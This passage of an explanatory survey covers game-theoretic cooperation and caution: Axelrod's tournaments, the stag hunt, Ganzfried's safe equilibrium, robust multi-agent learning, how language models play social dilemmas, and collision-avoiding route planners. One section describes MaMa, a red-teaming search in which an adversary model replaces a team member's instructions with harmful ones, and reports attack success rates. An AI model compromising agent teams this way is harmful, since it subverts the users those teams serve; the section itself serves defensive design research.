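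A program that always defects gets 1 point per round plus 4 more whenever its opponent cooperates. Against tit for tat, it would average 1.03 points per round over the match lengths of the second tournament. To equal tit for tat's average of 2.878, it would need its opponents to cooperate in 47 per cent of rounds even though it never cooperated. Most entries punished defection, and the programs that cooperated less than half the time finished in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking.

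Axelrod concluded that a successful program is never the first to defect, retaliates quickly, forgives, doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and is simple enough for others to understand. Based on this, *Evolutionary games on graphs* advises people to play something like tit for tat and, where possible, to split one large exchange into a series of many small ones with no known end.

Later work has shown that some of these lessons depend on which programs are entered. Entrants to the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many wrote programs to resemble it or get along with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds, which suited tit for tat very well. Luck also mattered, as tit for tat won about 63 per cent of Knight and colleagues' reruns and Borufsen's program won 31 per cent.

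Tit for tat also does poorly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of flipping, cooperation among the original entries fell to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program, which has a rule for escaping such cycles, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants had not expected noise.

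Adding a few outsiders changed the results less. Knight and colleagues tried every way of adding up to four programs from a library of 209, and tit for tat won between 61 and 85 per cent of these tournaments, depending on the number added. When they added all 209, it dropped out of the top 16. Most of the leading programs had been trained by computer for this game and did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Even so, each of the top 16 cooperated in at least 70 per cent of rounds. The evidence against constant defection is much stronger than the evidence that tit for tat is the best strategy, which is weak.

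### The stag hunt

A single round of the stag hunt can show whether a player is cautious or greedy, which a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can't. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does.

In the stag hunt, the maximin choice is to hunt hare. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gains nothing by hunting hare, so the only reason to do so is doubt about the other. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Competitive analysis measures against the worse equilibrium, so it again gives hunting hare a perfect score, even though each hunter gets half of what they would get if both hunted stag.

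With these payoffs, stag is the better choice if the other hunter will choose it with a probability above 1/2. Other payoffs change this threshold. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) measures how risky it is to attempt cooperation by the range of beliefs for which stag is the better choice. A maximin planner hunts hare even if that range covers almost every belief, because it acts as if the other hunter were certain to choose hare. A less extreme planner can assign hostility only a limited probability, as Ganzfried's safe equilibrium does.

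Cautious hunters may also never find out that they are wrong. If both hunt hare, each sees the other do so and has no reason to change. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a related result for large populations whose members keep adjusting their play. In the long run, the population settles on the equilibrium with the best worst case if its members are risk-averse enough, and on the one with the higher payoff if they are risk-seeking enough.

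*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of caution in an experiment. Learning programs with adjustable levels of caution played a stag hunt over many steps. The bold programs learned to hunt stag and reached a team return of nearly 60, while the most cautious settled on hare and reached about 20. The researchers then paired each program with a partner that made random errors. The cautious programs kept most of their return at every error rate, while the bold programs' return dropped sharply as errors became more frequent. Hunting hare was the better plan only for a program that could expect an unreliable partner.

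### What language models choose

Language models now act as agents that negotiate and trade for people, so researchers have begun to test how they play these games. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,535 realistic scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The researchers asked each of 15 models to advise both sides separately, then combined the two answers to get the outcome.

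| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | Both defect | Stag hunt: both choose stag | Both choose hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 1% | 70% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% | 31% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 53% | 85% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% | 26% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% | 20% | 49% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 32% | 57% | 19% |

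In the average stag hunt, the remaining 24 per cent were mismatches or answers that the researchers could not read as a choice. So at most about three in ten individual choices were for the guaranteed option.

A model that defects in the prisoner's dilemma is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3 Flash usually defected, but it almost always hunted stag in the stag hunt, where neither player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. GPT-5.2 cooperated in most of the prisoner's dilemmas but chose hare, the safe option, more often than most models in the stag hunts. Only Grok 4.1 Fast came close to playing the maximin strategy in both games, though it chose hare on both sides in only half of the stag hunts.

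The choices also depend heavily on presentation. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, both sides defected in 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 went from cooperating nearly every time to defecting every time. In the stag hunts, the models changed in different directions. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the stag outcome in 90 per cent of cases, up from 70, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84 per cent to 22.

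Some models that defect in a single round cooperate when the game is repeated. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games presented without a story, mostly for ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5, which always defected in the single-round version with bare payoffs, cooperated in the first round of the study's cooperation games at least 99 per cent of the time. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, played much like tit for tat, cooperating 93 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection.

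At the other extreme, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 per cent of rounds, and hardly more often with partners who had just cooperated. With the standard payoffs, a constant defector earns 14 points in ten rounds against tit for tat, while two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. GPT-5 Nano therefore gave up more than half of what it could have earned from a partner like Claude Opus 4.6. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, the same model reached mutual cooperation 49 per cent of the time, so its caution or greed is not fixed.

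The comparison between models is less precise than the figures make it look. Affonso's most capable models played only against fixed programs, once per pairing, while the smaller ones also played against one another. Cobben and colleagues' 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, gave advice in single encounters.

In Chicken, where swerving is the guaranteed option, most models are cautious. In Affonso's tests, 20 of 25 went straight in fewer than 9 per cent of rounds. Cobben and colleagues found that this caution can disappear when a model has reason to trust the other driver. They told six models that the two sides had exchanged messages or signed a contract. Across all the games, these assurances made good outcomes more common, and a trusted mediator's advice helped most. But in Chicken, models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight. Because both sides had the same assurance,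 crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

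## Can an agent plan for only some of the others being malicious?

An agent can plan for most of the others looking after their own interests and a few who might do anything. This lies between two extremes, which the game of Chicken illustrates. A maximin driver gives way to everybody, although hardly anybody wants a crash, while a driver who trusts everybody to be sensible crashes when somebody isn't.

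### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried makes this idea exact with a concept he calls *safe equilibrium*. The agent gives each other player a probability *h* of being hostile. If the player is hostile, it uses the strategy τ that minimises the agent's payoff. If it is rational, it uses a strategy ρ that is a best response to everybody else. The agent therefore faces the mixture

σ = *h* τ + (1 − *h*) ρ

and plays a best response to it. With *h* = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with *h* = 1 the agent plays a maximin strategy.

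Planning for a hostile player also covers opponents who are not malicious. Ganzfried points out that a sensible opponent may value the outcomes differently than the agent thinks, may have computed only an approximate equilibrium, or may be following a different equilibrium.

In Chicken, if the other driver goes straight with total probability *y*, swerving earns the agent −*y* on average and going straight earns 1 − 11*y*, so going straight is better only if *y* is below 1/10. A hostile driver always goes straight, because that hurts the agent most whichever move the agent makes.

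| Chance that the other driver is hostile | Agent | Other driver, if rational | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swerves 9 times in 10 | Goes straight 1 time in 10 | −0.1 |
| 0 | Always goes straight | Always swerves | 1 |
| 0.05 | Swerves 9 times in 10 | Goes straight 1 time in 19 | −0.1 |
| 0.05 | Always goes straight | Always swerves | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | Always swerves | Always goes straight | −1 |

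If the chance that the other driver is hostile is below 10 per cent, the agent need not change its behaviour. It can keep swerving nine times in ten, and rational drivers go straight a little less often, which makes up for the hostile ones. Above 10 per cent, the agent has to swerve every time. A rational driver who knows this goes straight every time, so the agent's average payoff drops to −1, its security level.

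The table also shows that a safe equilibrium is not always safe in the everyday sense. If 5 per cent of drivers are hostile, an agent that always goes straight crashes in one meeting out of 20. The agent also still has to choose among several equilibria, and always swerving is one of them at every value of *h*.

Ganzfried's other example is a defender who guards one of three targets against an attacker. In safe equilibrium, the defender plays its Nash strategy until *h* reaches 0.314 and its maximin strategy from 0.569 onward. Between those values, it plays a strategy that is neither.

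The thresholds come from the attacker's Nash equilibrium strategy, which is to attack the first target 31.4 per cent of the time and the second 43.1 per cent. The defender's Nash strategy does worst against an attack on the first target, so a hostile attacker chooses that one. As long as hostile attackers make up less than 31.4 per cent of attackers, rational ones can attack the first target less often and keep its total share of attacks the same.

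In this game the defender averages −0.96 in the safe equilibrium at every level of hostility. Its maximin strategy guarantees the same average against any attacker, as the cautious strategy did in Aumann's game, so a defender who is unsure of *h* may as well use it. The Nash strategy averages −3.06 if the attack always falls on the first target.

Assuming that only some of the others are malicious helps more when the players have interests in common. In the stag hunt, if one partner in ten is hostile and hunts hare while the rest hunt stag, an agent that hunts stag averages 3.6, while one that plays maximin gets 2.

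### Finding a safe equilibrium

Ganzfried proves that every game with finitely many players and moves has a safe equilibrium. For two players, the proof splits each player into two, one hostile and one rational. This gives an ordinary four-player game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

Computing a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. To prove this, Ganzfried gives each player an extra move that is disastrous for both. The hostile version of each player always uses it, which leaves the rational versions playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding safe equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly.

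Small games can still be solved on a laptop. Ganzfried's exact method took an average of 0.7 seconds for two players with 20 moves each. For three players, it took 4.9 seconds with four moves each and nearly eight minutes with five. An approximate method solved three-player games with 25 moves each in 1.7 seconds, but its strategies fell 0.06 to 0.09 short of exact ones on average, in games with payoffs between 0 and 1.

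Unlike a maximin strategy, a safe equilibrium also requires the payoffs of the others, which an agent among strangers may not know.

### Where should the probabilities come from?

Ganzfried leaves *h* to the agent's prior beliefs and its knowledge of the field, and suggests larger values where mistakes can kill people, as in driving or national security. This confuses how likely others are to be hostile with how much harm a mistake would do, and the payoffs already include that harm.

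The size of the possible loss does determine how precisely the agent needs to know *h*. In Chicken, if a crash is *C* times as bad as giving way, going straight is better than giving way only when the other driver goes straight less than one time in *C*. With *C* = 10, a rough guess is often good enough. With *C* = 10,000, the agent would have to know that fewer than one driver in 10,000 will go straight. Nobody can know that about strangers, so an agent that rounds its estimate up for safety ends up with the maximin strategy.

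An agent with records of the others' past play can use them to model how the others will act. Ganzfried suggests replacing the worst-case strategy with such a model, which extends the restricted Nash response to games with common interests or several players.

Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control*, avoid the probability. The agent decides the largest average loss it will accept, then chooses among the strategies that stay within that limit whatever the opponent does. In one of their examples, one move earns a player 2 or −3, depending on the opponent, and the other earns −1 or 2. If she plays the first with probability 3/8, she guarantees herself an average of 1/8. If she only needs to avoid losing money on average, she can choose any probability between 1/3 and 2/5, according to her guess about the opponent.

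The floor is easier to justify than a probability that the others are malicious, because it depends on the agent's own resources and not on the others' intentions. But the agent still needs to predict what the others will do to choose among the strategies that stay above the floor.

Other methods assume that opponents deviate only a limited amount from what the agent expects. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) introduced *strategically robust equilibria*, which protect each player against a chosen amount of deviation. As that amount grows, these equilibria range from Nash equilibrium to maximin play. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the idea to systems that change over time.

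### Combining a prediction with two kinds of protection

A wrong prediction can hurt an agent because the other player is pursuing its own interests more cleverly than expected, or because it is trying to harm the agent. These are equivalent in a zero-sum game but not in a general-sum game, and Damer and Gini (2017) handle them with separate settings in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*.

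Their method, *restricted Stackelberg response with safety*, takes a prediction of the other player's strategy and two numbers:

- The weight *w* is the agent's confidence in the prediction. With probability 1 − *w*, the agent assumes that the other player knows the agent's mix and plays a best response to it.
- The risk factor *r* is how far the agent's average payoff may fall below its security level against any opponent.

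The agent chooses the strategy that earns the most under the first assumption without breaking the second limit. Finding it takes one linear program for each of the other player's moves. "Stackelberg" is economists' term for a situation where one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Nobody goes first in these games, but planning as if the other player can see the agent's mix of moves is a convenient way to prepare for a clever opponent.

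Damer and Gini's main example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, each of which beats two others. A win earns 1 and a loss −1. When the two moves differ, both players also gain or lose 0.5, depending on the pair. The only Nash equilibrium is an even mix of the five moves, which earns each player 0 on average.

Suppose the agent predicts rock and sets *r* at 1.5, which rules nothing out. If *w* is below 0.6, it plays Spock, which beats rock, 60 per cent of the time and scissors the other 40. This averages 0.7 if the prediction is right, and also against a player who responds to the mix, because rock is then a best reply for that player. If *w* is above 0.6, the agent always plays Spock, which gets 1.5 if the prediction is right but −0.5 against a player who responds to that strategy. Switching from the mix to Spock alone therefore gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses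 1.2 against a player who responds, and the expected gain and loss are equal when *w* is 0.6.

A small *r* overrides the weight. With *r* = 0 the agent plays a maximin strategy however confident it is.

During repeated play, the agent updates *w* by comparing how well the prediction and the best-response assumption have each explained the other player's moves. It sets *r* using McCracken and Bowling's method, which lets it risk more when it has already earned more above its security level.

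Damer and Gini tested the method in matches of 100 rounds, deliberately using a crude predictor that assumes the other player never changes. In the five-move game, the agent needed 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a player who always responded to its mix, and then did better than the methods built on equilibrium or pure caution. Against an opponent that always did the most harm, the agent fell back on its maximin strategy, but the same method without the risk limit did not.

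The Traveller's Dilemma shows how much an agent can gain this way. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 1 extra and the other loses 1. Any pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium, because naming one less than the other player earns no more than matching it. The cautious choice is 1, which guarantees the agent its security level of 1. But if the other player knows that the agent will name 10, its best reply is 9 or 10, and the agent gets at least 8. At worst the agent gets 0, so it risks one point to gain at least seven. In the experiment, the methods that planned for a responding player did well against such a player, while the others ended up naming 1 or close to it.

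The agent was vulnerable to an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then switched to a best response. By then the agent had built up a large risk allowance and was confident in its prediction, so it did not react until its predictor caught up. A learning method that made no predictions reacted faster. Damer and Gini also note that a mildly hostile opponent drives their agent down to its security level, even though offering that opponent a better deal might earn the agent more. They have no guarantee for the way the agent learns *w*.

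### Making exploitation unprofitable

The opponent's behaviour may also depend on how the agent treats it. An agent known to give way attracts people who take advantage of that. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use a milder form of Chicken, in which the drivers get 0.5 each if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. A learner that always plays the best response will swerve forever against a driver who always goes straight, getting 0.25 each round. If the two took turns swerving, each would average 0.625.

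Their algorithm, *Lead and Follow Fairly* (LAFF), prepares for three kinds of opponent. One kind follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last few rounds. Another learns to respond to whatever the agent does, though it may insist on a fair share. The last may do anything. LAFF has four ways of playing:

- As a follower, it learns the best response to the opponent.
- As a bully, it insists on the deal that is best for itself and that the opponent would still rather accept than be punished.
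- As a fair leader, it insists on a deal that gives both players as equal a gain over their security levels as possible.
- As a cautious player, it uses its maximin strategy.

LAFF starts with the most optimistic assumption about its opponent and moves to less optimistic ones as needed. Each way of playing has a target payoff, and LAFF switches to the next when its average payoff falls clearly below the target. If the opponent breaks the deal, LAFF punishes it by holding it to its security level for a few rounds. If LAFF is playing as a follower and even its best response earns less than a fair share, it stops adapting and becomes the fair leader. It also becomes the fair leader if it is playing cautiously and the opponent is profiting too much from its caution.

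DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's average shortfall shrinks towards zero against each kind of opponent. The shortfall is measured against a benchmark that depends on the opponent. For an opponent that may do anything, the benchmark is LAFF's security level. An opponent with a fixed rule cannot do better in the long run by denying LAFF a fair share than by accepting the fair deal. The proof leaves out opponents who earn more than the fair share while LAFF plays its maximin strategy, because LAFF gives up its own guarantee in order to punish them.

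They then ran a tournament among eight algorithms in 11 games, with 200,000 rounds per match. The table shows average payoffs per round for some pairings. Bully always insists on its own best deal, and Q-learning is a pure follower.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bully | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| LAFF | Bully | 0.55 | 0.61 |
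| LAFF | LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Bully | Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Because LAFF refused to give in to Bully, it earned 0.13 less per round than Q-learning did, but it cut Bully's winnings by 0.24. A person choosing a program to play against LAFF would do better with LAFF than with Bully. In a simulated population where successful programs spread, LAFF took over on average. However, the simulation scored each program by the worse of its results in the two seats, which favours even-handed programs. Bully against Q-learning was also an equilibrium, so the tournament does not show that everyone would settle on LAFF.

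LAFF punished too readily in some cases. In one game it treated another sophisticated program as an exploiter and did worse as a result. In three games its shortfall against harmless opponents kept growing, possibly because 200,000 rounds were too few for its tests. It also punishes opponents who hurt it without benefiting themselves, which serves no purpose because they had no incentive to hurt it.

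### Teams with one bad member

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. They learn to rely on one another, which becomes a weakness if one of them breaks down or an attacker takes control of it. Engineers call a failure *Byzantine* when the faulty agent may do anything and the others don't know which agent it is.

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train agents to estimate which teammates are hostile and to update that estimate from what they observe. They argue that some earlier methods were too conservative in treating every teammate as a possible enemy, because an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team. During training, an adversary takes over a team member and learns to do as much damage as possible, while the others learn to recognise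 it and work around it.

In the long run, this approach provably does at least as well against the worst adversary as a policy that never updates its suspicions, because its estimates converge to the truth. The guarantee doesn't cover the early rounds, when the team has little evidence, and it assumes that the attacker picks its target at the start and keeps to it.

The method was tested in a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and a battle in the video game StarCraft II, with one team member under hostile control. The team earned close to the maximum possible reward in all three, about as much as a team that knew from the start which member was hostile. Without an attacker, it did about as well as a team trained by a standard method with no protection against hostile members.

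The StarCraft battles show where the other teams went wrong. In one, the hostile unit walked away from the fight and two teammates followed, leaving one to face three enemies. In another, it moved forward as if to help. Two damaged units retreated, believing it was covering them, and left a weaker teammate exposed.

A much larger study from the same laboratory, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance. Teams that cooperated well also coped well with mild disturbances, but less so as the disturbances became more severe. Protection against one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others. Teams that could handle small errors by all members could still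 fail when one member made large errors, and teams that could handle wrong actions could fail when members received wrong observations.

The two studies disagree on whether the belief-based method also holds up against distorted observations. The 2023 experiments found that it did, while the 2025 study cites it as an example of a method that does not. A designer who plans for some members being malicious has to decide what those members can do, as well as how many there are.

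The 2025 study also suggests that protection need not reduce ordinary performance. Better training settings alone improved cooperation by 53 per cent, resistance to disturbances by 35 per cent and recovery afterwards by 60 per cent. Many teams could evidently have improved much further in both protection and performance before having to give up one for the other.

### Designing teams of language-model agents

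Teams of language-model agents divide a job into roles such as planning, booking and checking, and a team's structure affects how much damage a faulty member can do. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted mistakes into agents' answers. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in a hierarchical team and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two other structures. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that wrong messages misled language-model agents less easily than traditional agents, regardless of which members could talk to each other.

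*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) automates the search for a good structure. One language model, the designer, proposes a team, including its members, their tools and who may talk to whom. Another, the adversary, chooses a member and replaces its instructions with harmful ones. It makes 25 attempts and reports the five that did the most harm. The designer then revises the team, and the cycle repeats 25 times. The program picks the design with the highest sum of two scores, one for the quality of its ordinary work and one for safety under attack. A language model gives both scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

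The starting designs already had common safeguards, such as limiting each agent to the tools it needs, and were nearly harmless without an attack. Their safety scores fell sharply when one member was compromised. The table compares the starting designs with those from MaMa and shows how the quality of ordinary work changed when the designer prepared for more compromised members.

| Task | Safety under attack: starting design | Safety under attack: MaMa, planning for one | Quality, planning for one | Quality, planning for two | Quality, planning for three |
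|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Personal assistant | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Financial articles | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Writing code | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Planning for one compromised member kept quality close to that of teams designed for quality alone. Compared with the starting design, quality stayed about the same in travel planning and rose in the other three tasks. When the plan allowed for three compromised members, average quality fell from 3.7 to 2.9, and the personal assistant became nearly useless.

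Planning for more compromised members did little to improve safety. The average safety score was 4.2 when the designer planned for one compromised member, 4.3 for two and 4.1 for three. If the scores for two and three come from attacks on more members, keeping safety about the same is still an achievement. But most teams designed against a single attacker also stayed safe with up to three compromised members, and safety dropped steeply only when the adversary controlled more than half the team.

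Many of the designs require one member to request any risky action, another to draft it and a third to approve it, so a compromised member cannot complete the action alone. Members also watch one another and try to repair any damage. The search takes two to five days per task.

MaMa's worst case is the most harmful attack its adversary found, and a stronger adversary might find a worse one. The adversary was Qwen3 32B, a small open model well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The scores are therefore an upper bound on how safe the teams are, much as the best known attack on KataGo gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. Nöther and colleagues also tried attacks with a fixed goal, so that a rule could check whether they succeeded without a judge. These succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts against the starting travel-planning team and 17 per cent against MaMa's. For writing code,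 the rate fell from 47 to 25 per cent.

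## How do safe-agents perform among strangers in route planning?

Zhu and Lin's safe-agent drops every move that another agent could turn into a collision. Unlike the planners in the last section, it doesn't need an estimate of how many other agents are hostile or of what a hostile agent can do. Zhu and Lin compared it with twelve other planners, most of which try to work out where the other agents are going.

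### One agent on a shared grid

The controlled agent must cross a grid with obstacles to reach a goal cell. It shares the grid with one to 49 other agents, which have their own goals. According to MARP's *Quick Start*, a guide to the researchers' test software, each agent stays where it is or moves to one of the four neighbouring cells at every step, and all agents move at the same time. The controlled agent can see the others' positions but not their goals or how they choose their moves. It receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for any collision.

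A warehouse operator who controls every robot can avoid collisions by planning all the paths together. MARP's *Search* has code for this and for planning each path while ignoring the other robots, which can lead to collisions. The controlled agent in this task falls between the two cases because it has to allow for the other agents but cannot direct them.

### Guessing where the others are going

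Ten of the thirteen planners use a list of possible *types* for each other agent. A type gives the probability of each of an agent's actions (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019, *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*). Zhu and Lin use one type for each open cell the agent could be heading for. An agent of that type takes a shortest path to the cell, apart from a tiny chance of a random step.

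On the smallest map, the other agent has 30 possible goals, and the planner starts by giving each a probability of 1/30. Suppose the shortest paths to ten of them begin with a step to the left. If the agent steps left, the probability of each of those ten rises to about 1/10, and the probabilities of the other twenty drop almost to zero. After a few steps, usually only a handful of goals remain likely.

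The best possible plan also allows for what the planner will learn on the way. If *S* is the position of everybody on the grid and *b* is the planner's belief about the others' goals, the value of a situation is

*V*(*S*, *b*) = max over *a* of E[ *R* + γ *V*(*S*′, *b*′) ]

Here *a* is the planner's move, *R* is the immediate reward or penalty, γ is the discount on later rewards, and *S*′ and *b*′ are the position and the belief after everyone has moved. The average is over the others' possible moves, weighted by the belief. Minimax search would use the most harmful of those moves instead of the average.

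Solving this equation exactly took about two hours for two agents on a 3-by-3 grid, so planners for larger maps approximate the solution. Zhu and Lin describe them all as versions of one three-layer search. The planner first searches some steps ahead while simulating how its belief will change, then searches further with the belief fixed, and finally estimates the rest with a quick rule. As with Shapley's backup, each step of search multiplies the error in those final estimates by at most γ.

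The shortcuts can lengthen the route. In one example on the 3-by-3 grid, the exact planner reached its goal in five steps. A planner that solved the problem separately for each possible goal of the other agent and averaged the answers took six steps. Planners that kept the belief fixed took seven.

Searching every possibility soon becomes impossible. According to Zhu and Lin's formula, each step of a full search multiplies the work by the number of the planner's own moves, the number of combinations of the other agents' goals, and the number of combinations of their moves. This factor is 5 × 30 × 5 = 750 for two agents on the smallest map, and about 384 million for four agents on a map with 85 possible goals each.

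The thirteen planners fall into six groups:

- One ignores the others and follows the shortest path.
- Two are safe-agents, in a plain and an enhanced version.
- Two freeze the belief and solve the resulting problem exactly. One of them updates the belief after every step and solves the problem again.
- Three use a neural network trained in advance by reinforcement learning, and one of these also searches ahead.
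- Two imagine goals for the others, compute collision-free paths for everybody, and follow their own part of the result.
- Three use such joint paths only to estimate how good a position is, and search ahead from there. One of them searches every move and two use Monte Carlo tree search.

A set of collision-free paths with the shortest total length is a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can shorten its own path without hitting another. The planners in the last two groups use a fast program that finds a set with a total length at most 20 per cent above the shortest. Such a plan only works if the other agents follow their parts too.

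### The safe-agent's rule

At each step, a safe-agent rejects any of its five moves that could lead to a collision, given the actions each other agent could take in that step. From the remaining moves, it picks the one that leaves the shortest distance to its goal, measured as if the grid were otherwise empty. In effect, this is a one-step minimax search with an infinite penalty for collisions.

On a grid, another agent may stay where it is or step into any neighbouring cell, so the safe-agent only enters or remains in cells that no other agent occupies or stands next to.

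The rule can leave the agent waiting forever. Take an open grid with three rows, *a*, *b* and *c*, and five columns. The safe-agent stands at *b1* and its goal is *b5*, so its only shortest path runs along row *b*. Another agent has reached its own goal at *b3* and stopped there. The safe-agent will not step to *b2*, because the agent at *b3* could step there too. Its goal is four steps from *b1* but five from *a1* or *c1*, so it stays where it is, and it makes the same choice at every later step because nothing changes. Robots in crowds can freeze for a similar reason.

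The detour would not have helped in this grid. Cells *a3* and *c3* both border *b3*, so the rule forbids them too, and the stopped agent blocks all three rows.

Zhu and Lin therefore built an *enhanced safe-agent* that also uses the fact that agents never move again after reaching their goals. If a nearby agent has stood still for long enough, the enhanced version treats it as an obstacle and plans a new shortest path around it. In the example, it would wait for a while and then reach *b5* in six steps through row *a* or *c*.

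### Can an agent run out of safe moves?

A safe-agent can run out of safe moves even if every earlier move was safe. Suppose it stands at the closed end of a corridor one cell wide, with another agent two cells away. Staying is safe, so the safe-agent may stay. The other agent then steps into the cell between them. Staying is now unsafe because the other agent could step into the safe-agent's cell, and moving is unsafe because the other agent could stay where it is.

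A single pursuer cannot trap a safe-agent on open ground. If the pursuer stands next to the safe-agent, the three cells on the safe-agent's other sides are out of its reach. Two pursuers can trap a safe-agent in a corner, with one beside it and the other diagonal to it.

The rule therefore protects the agent one step at a time, and only while a safe move exists. A planner that looked further ahead could avoid dead ends. But like paranoid search in long games, it could rate every plan the same, because enough hostile agents can permanently block almost any route. The safe-agent looks only one step ahead, so it still has a reason to move towards its goal.

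### Five maps and three kinds of strangers

The controlled agent met three groups of opponents. In the "rational" group, some agents take the shortest path to their goals and ignore the other agents, others do the same but occasionally move at random, and others are safe-agents. The "malicious" agents are chasers, which head for the controlled agent with some probability and for their own goals otherwise. In self-play, every agent on the map runs the same planner.

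The numbers of open cells in the table follow from the counts of possible positions that Zhu and Lin give.

| Map | Agents | Open cells | Average shortest path | Maximum route length | Runs per planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 31 | 4.2 | 32 | 500 |
| 12 × 12 | 2 | 86 | 6.8 | 48 | 1,000 |
| 12 × 12 | 4 | 86 | 6.6 | 48 | 1,500 |
| 18 × 18 | 20 | 219 | 11.1 | 144 | 1,000 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 819 | 23.2 | 256 | 500 |

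A planner's score is its average route length, so lower is better. A run in which the agent collides or never arrives counts as the maximum length for the map.

| Map and opponents | Ignores others | Safe-agent | Enhanced safe-agent | Best of the ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, 2 agents: rational | 7.25 | 7.33 | 4.95 | 4.74 |
| malicious | 12.33 | 5.18 | 5.18 | 4.96 |
| self-play | 9.19 | 9.96 | 5.98 | 4.96 |
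| 12 × 12, 2 agents: rational | 9.42 | 9.60 | 7.14 | 7.13 |
| malicious | 17.40 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.28 |
| self-play | 11.18 | 11.60 | 7.70 | 7.05 |
| 12 × 12, 4 agents: rational | 13.40 | 13.53 | 8.44 | 8.26 |
| malicious | 20.89 | 11.43 | 11.76 | 13.65 |
| self-play | 27.42 | 27.45 | 11.59 | 9.56 |
| 18 × 18, 20 agents: rational | 88.45 | 73.92 | 35.52 | 56.04 |
| malicious | 96.27 | 40.26 | 40.62 | 64.02 |
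| self-play | 144.00 | 49.27 | 67.38 | 144.00 |
| 32 × 32, 50 agents: rational | 182.01 | 111.80 | 74.60 | 119.26 |
| malicious | 193.73 | 79.42 | 79.84 | 132.87 |
| self-play | 256.00 | 76.65 | 209.15 | none could run |

One of the two safe versions had the best score in seven of the fifteen cases, including all six on the two largest maps. On the maps with two agents, a planner that searched thoroughly or solved the problem exactly always scored at least slightly better.

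The plain safe-agent did better against chasers than against rational opponents on all five maps. A chaser keeps moving, so the path ahead soon clears, while a rational opponent may reach its goal and stay there, blocking the path permanently. The plain and enhanced versions scored exactly the same against a single chaser, probably because it never stood still long enough to count as an obstacle.

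Against rational opponents on the three smaller maps, the plain safe-agent scored slightly worse than the planner that ignores other agents, though the differences could easily be due to chance. On the smallest map, both scores correspond to failure in roughly one run in nine. The planner that ignores others can fail only by colliding, but the safe-agent must have failed mostly by waiting, since its score improved from 7.33 to 4.95 once it could go around stopped agents.

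Planners that relied on the other agents' cooperation did badly against chasers. A planner that followed an imagined set of joint paths scored 12.30 against the chaser on the smallest map, almost the same as one that ignored the chaser. Zhu and Lin note that updating beliefs can even hurt against chasers. A chaser heads for a moving target, so any guess that it has a fixed goal is wrong.

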